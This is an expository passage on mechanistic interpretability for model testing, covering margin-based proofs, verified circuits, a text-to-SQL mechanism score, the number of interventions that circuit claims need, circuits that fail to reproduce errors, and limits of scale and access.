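Another kind of proof uses decision margins. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The team built an idealised network from their explanation, then calculated a lower limit on its margin for each input and an upper limit on how far the real network's logits depart from the ideal ones. If the departure is too small to erase the margin, the real network's answer must be correct. The 2e bound uses the same reasoning, with the explanation here supplying the exact logits.

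The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks and was about three times as fast as running every input. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound from either of two different explanations that earlier research groups had proposed for the same kind of network. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between competing explanations, even when they save little time.

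Work on larger models has so far required changing the model first. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies how a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed a rescaling step from the model, replaced the relevant attention heads with short readable programs, and retrained only the parts attached to those programs. A computer could then prove that the resulting circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

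It also proved that these choices would stay the same despite some internal error. In the rebuilt model, the logits depend linearly on the final list of activations, so the formula for an attack on a linear classifier gives the largest possible loss of margin. Shifting each number in that list by up to 0.01 would not change any answer, and even the least secure answer would stay the same with shifts of up to 0.015.

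These guarantees apply only to the rebuilt circuit and the listed prompts. Before Somani installed the programs, small circuits in the model nearly matched its answers but repeatedly failed on new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, only a circuit containing all 144 heads matched the model's answers exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs rather than a fixed list, but its experiments use vision models.

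### Scoring a text-to-SQL model by its mechanism

Some researchers want to include the mechanism in a model's test score. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a model that translates English into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, the model should translate "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" into "SELECT website FROM backup". The names "website" and "backup" come from the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns. They trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schema in every example and one without any schemas.

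They then changed one word in each of 100 prompts and applied three rules:

1. The change must shift the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names by more than 0.4.
2. Copying the original activation at that word's position back into a single layer must undo at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that works most often across all the examples must also work for this one.

The table compares the results with ordinary accuracy, which the researchers measured by giving each model prompts in the format it was trained on:

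| Measure | Trained with schemas | Trained without schemas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column names correct | 99.1% | 93.5% | 5.6 points |
| Entire query correct | 94.0% | 72.1% | 21.9 points |
| All three rules passed | 76% | 59% | 17 points |

Habibi and colleagues conclude that their rules reveal a difference that accuracy hides, because a 17-point gap is much larger than a 5.6-point one. But the models already differed by 21.9 points in their share of entirely correct queries. An even clearer output test was to remove the schemas from the test prompts. The model trained with schemas then got no queries entirely right, and its score for names fell to 40.4%, which shows without any internal analysis that it depends on the schema.

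A pass rate of 59% for a model that never saw a schema in training is also hard to interpret. The first rule uses only logits, so it doesn't test the mechanism. The second rule is easy to pass in the earliest layers, where the activation at a word's position contains little besides the word itself, so copying that activation is almost the same as putting the original word back. In the model trained with schemas, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passing examples.

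The model trained with schemas stayed 10 to 20 points ahead when the researchers tried other thresholds, so the difference is probably real. But with only 100 examples, its size is uncertain, very roughly 4 to 30 points. The paper also gives two values for the average difference in sensitivity to the changed word, 1.23 logits in the text and 0.93 in a table. The study shows that the two models process schema words differently, but its accuracy figures weaken the case that testers needed to look inside the models to discover this.

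### How many experiments a circuit claim needs

Claims about circuits rest on a limited number of interventions, so they can be wrong by chance. He et al., who found circuits of two to four units in 30 parity networks with perfect accuracy, also provide a way to calculate how much evidence such a claim needs.

A typical claim is that some group of at most three attention heads carries the answer in more than 90% of cases. To test a group, a researcher copies its activations from another prompt and records whether the model switches to that prompt's answer. The information distance is the average amount of evidence per trial that separates the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If D is this distance and α the accepted risk of a false claim, the researcher needs on average at least

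ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the position of a tester who sees only outputs and has to distinguish two networks that behave identically.

For a single group of heads, a threshold of 90% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives:

| True success rate | Information distance | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
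| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Moving ten times closer to the threshold makes the claim about a hundred times as expensive to establish.

A claim about circuit size can take many trials to verify even if it seems to have plenty of room to spare. Circuit size here means the number of heads in the smallest group with a success rate above 90%. Suppose a circuit has two heads and a researcher claims it has fewer than four. If the best group of up to three heads succeeds in only 90.1% of cases, a tiny change to the network could push every such group below the threshold, and the size would jump from two to at least four. The researcher would need about 540,000 trials to rule this out. He and his colleagues call such a jump a cliff. The number of trials needed depends on the distance to the cliff, not on the difference between two heads and four.

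The researchers applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads is enough. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these counts fell within the range they had predicted. Proving that no smaller group is enough takes more interventions, because it means ruling out each one. This took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model, and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs.

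Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the result. When the best group was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice led to false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

A certificate makes the first of the four steps more reliable, but it doesn't complete the second. We can know that three heads carry the answer on a certain kind of prompt without knowing what they compute, and so without knowing which inputs they will fail on.

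### Circuits that explain successes but not errors

Researchers usually look for the parts of a network that produce correct answers, but other parts may cause its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined circuits for a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

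The researchers replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations and compared the circuit's choice of name with the full model's. Four circuits, found by different methods, matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the correct answer. Someone who used these circuits to predict the model's failures would miss most of them.

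Narrow margins explain part of the difference. Models tend to make errors where the top two logits are close, so a circuit that differs slightly from the model can give a different answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had similarly small gaps between the top two logits. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, on difficult science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. In the name task, however, every circuit still matched correct answers better than errors.

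The missing information was elsewhere in the network. Zhang and colleagues added 63 components, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of those errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A search for a circuit that predicts failures should therefore include the model's errors from the start, but that may not be enough. Giving errors half the weight in one automated search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

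Some circuits do better, reproducing the model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In a task about completing a program's documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Its lower agreement on correct answers still makes it less complete overall.

### Backup components and misleading interventions

Ablation can miss a component if another takes over its function. The circuit for the name task includes backup heads that copy the right name when the main heads are disabled. Disabling the main heads may then change the answer very little, even though they normally copy the name.

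Quirke and colleagues encountered this problem with a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts. They kept only the parts that ablation had marked as useful and replaced the rest with averages. Addition kept 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction kept about half when the answer was positive and 37% when it was negative. Restoring about ten attention heads raised subtraction to at least 94%. These heads provided the same information about borrowing, the subtraction counterpart of carrying, so disabling any one of them had almost no effect.

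Retraining can create the same difficulty. Somani installed a readable program in a very small transformer, then retrained the network in the ordinary way. The network recovered its performance by routing the computation around the program, so the program no longer explained the network's correct answers.

The result also depends on what replaces the disabled parts. In the name task, the hand-found circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors when the replacements were averages, and 40.6% when they came from other prompts. In a five-digit addition network, the same change lowered the accuracy the circuit retained from 94% to 62% of the original. The wording of the prompts also affects the result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes research in which a standard search found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour after researchers paraphrased the prompts.

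### Scale, cost and access

The complete algorithms and the proofs from unmodified weights come from networks with one to three layers, most of them built for a single task. Explanations of large language models are partial. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers who traced circuits at scale gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these explanations covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the known circuit handles an input correctly, a tester still can't conclude that the model will, without knowing how the rest of the model contributes.

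Signals that are easier to measure can sometimes predict failures just as well. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models were more likely to solve a problem in a new format if it engaged the same components as in the familiar format. But entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, explained at least as much of the variation. A tester can calculate entropy from the output probabilities alone.

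Ablation and patching require reading and changing a model's activations, which outsiders can't do if they can only exchange text with it. Partial access may not be enough either. He and colleagues give the example of estimating a four-unit network's integrated information, a measure of how strongly its parts act as a whole. With one unit unrecorded, any reliable estimate had to leave a range of uncertainty at least 84% as wide as the largest possible value, however many trials they ran.

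Testing for a predicted failure doesn't require access to a model's internals. Someone who has found that an open network is weak on sums with chained carries can try the same sums on a closed model. Wrong answers would expose a fault there too, but correct answers would reveal little about the closed model's other weaknesses, since it may use a different algorithm.
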